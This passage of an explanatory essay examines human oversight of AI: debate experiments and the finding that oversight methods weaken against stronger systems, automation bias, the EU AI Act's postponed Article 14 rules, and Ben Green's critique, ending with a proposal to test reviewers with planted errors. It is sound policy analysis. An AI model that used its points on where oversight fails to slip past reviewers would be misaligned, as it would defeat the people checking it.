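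The comparison with consultancy also overstates the benefit of debate, because few people would keep using an assistant that was wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues used a more realistic comparison, in which participants knew that the model was usually right. Those who first read its arguments for both answers were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who did not. The overall benefit was not significant, but the arguments did help when the model was wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, a one-round debate neither helped nor hurt.

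Debate may also work less well as the systems it oversees improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research that compared oversight methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

In a library, the more immediate problem is time. Each session in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes. At that rate, debating all 13 terms on a MEDLINE record would take almost two and a half hours. A library would have time to do this only for a few disputed subjects. Debating the terms on the list also would not reveal any that were missing.

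### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will soon require some organizations to provide for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in hiring, education and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, detect malfunctions and interpret its output. The system must also reach its users in a form that enables overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias. Subject indexing would not ordinarily count as high-risk.

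The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems on August 2, 2026, but an amending law came into force on July 27, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the high-risk rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives delays in preparing technical standards and national systems for checking compliance as the reason for the postponement.

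Being aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough to prevent it. The fact-checking workers received several warnings that the model's information could mislead them, but those who saw its reasoning and verdict still made errors by following it. In the Missouri experiment, a warning barely reduced the analysts' agreement with a language model. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, even a well-designed screen can fail to help if an employer gives reviewers only 30 seconds per case.

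### Whether mandatory oversight can do harm

Ben Green raises a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), arguing that people generally cannot perform the oversight such policies expect of them. As a result, he says, the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and give agencies and vendors someone else to blame when things go wrong. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review.

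Whether imperfect oversight is better than none depends on what an agency would have done without it. Suppose an algorithm would wrongly refuse 1,000 benefit claims a year, and reviewers catch 400 of those refusals. If the agency was going to use the algorithm anyway, the reviewers have spared 400 people. But if it adopted the algorithm only because it could promise human review, and its staff used to wrongly refuse 300 claims a year, the review policy has doubled the number of wrongful refusals from 300 to 600.

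Defenders of the AI Act can also say that it does not rely on human oversight alone. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's summary of the proposed delay, lists the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. If regulators enforce these, a company could not excuse a bad system by assigning someone to watch it. That is a good answer in principle, but because the rules have been postponed, nobody yet knows how well these requirements will work.

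The fact-checking experiment also suggests that people can oversee AI, since people and the model together scored 91.3 percent, while the model alone scored 87.7. But this required accurate confidence scores, carefully chosen evidence and several people voting on each difficult case, and few employers who say that a human checks the output have similar arrangements.

Green's demand for evidence is therefore the most useful part of his argument, and regulators could adopt it without giving up on human review. They could ask an organization to plant errors, then report how many its reviewers corrected and how often they changed correct output. An inspector could check those figures much more easily than a reviewer's awareness of automation bias.
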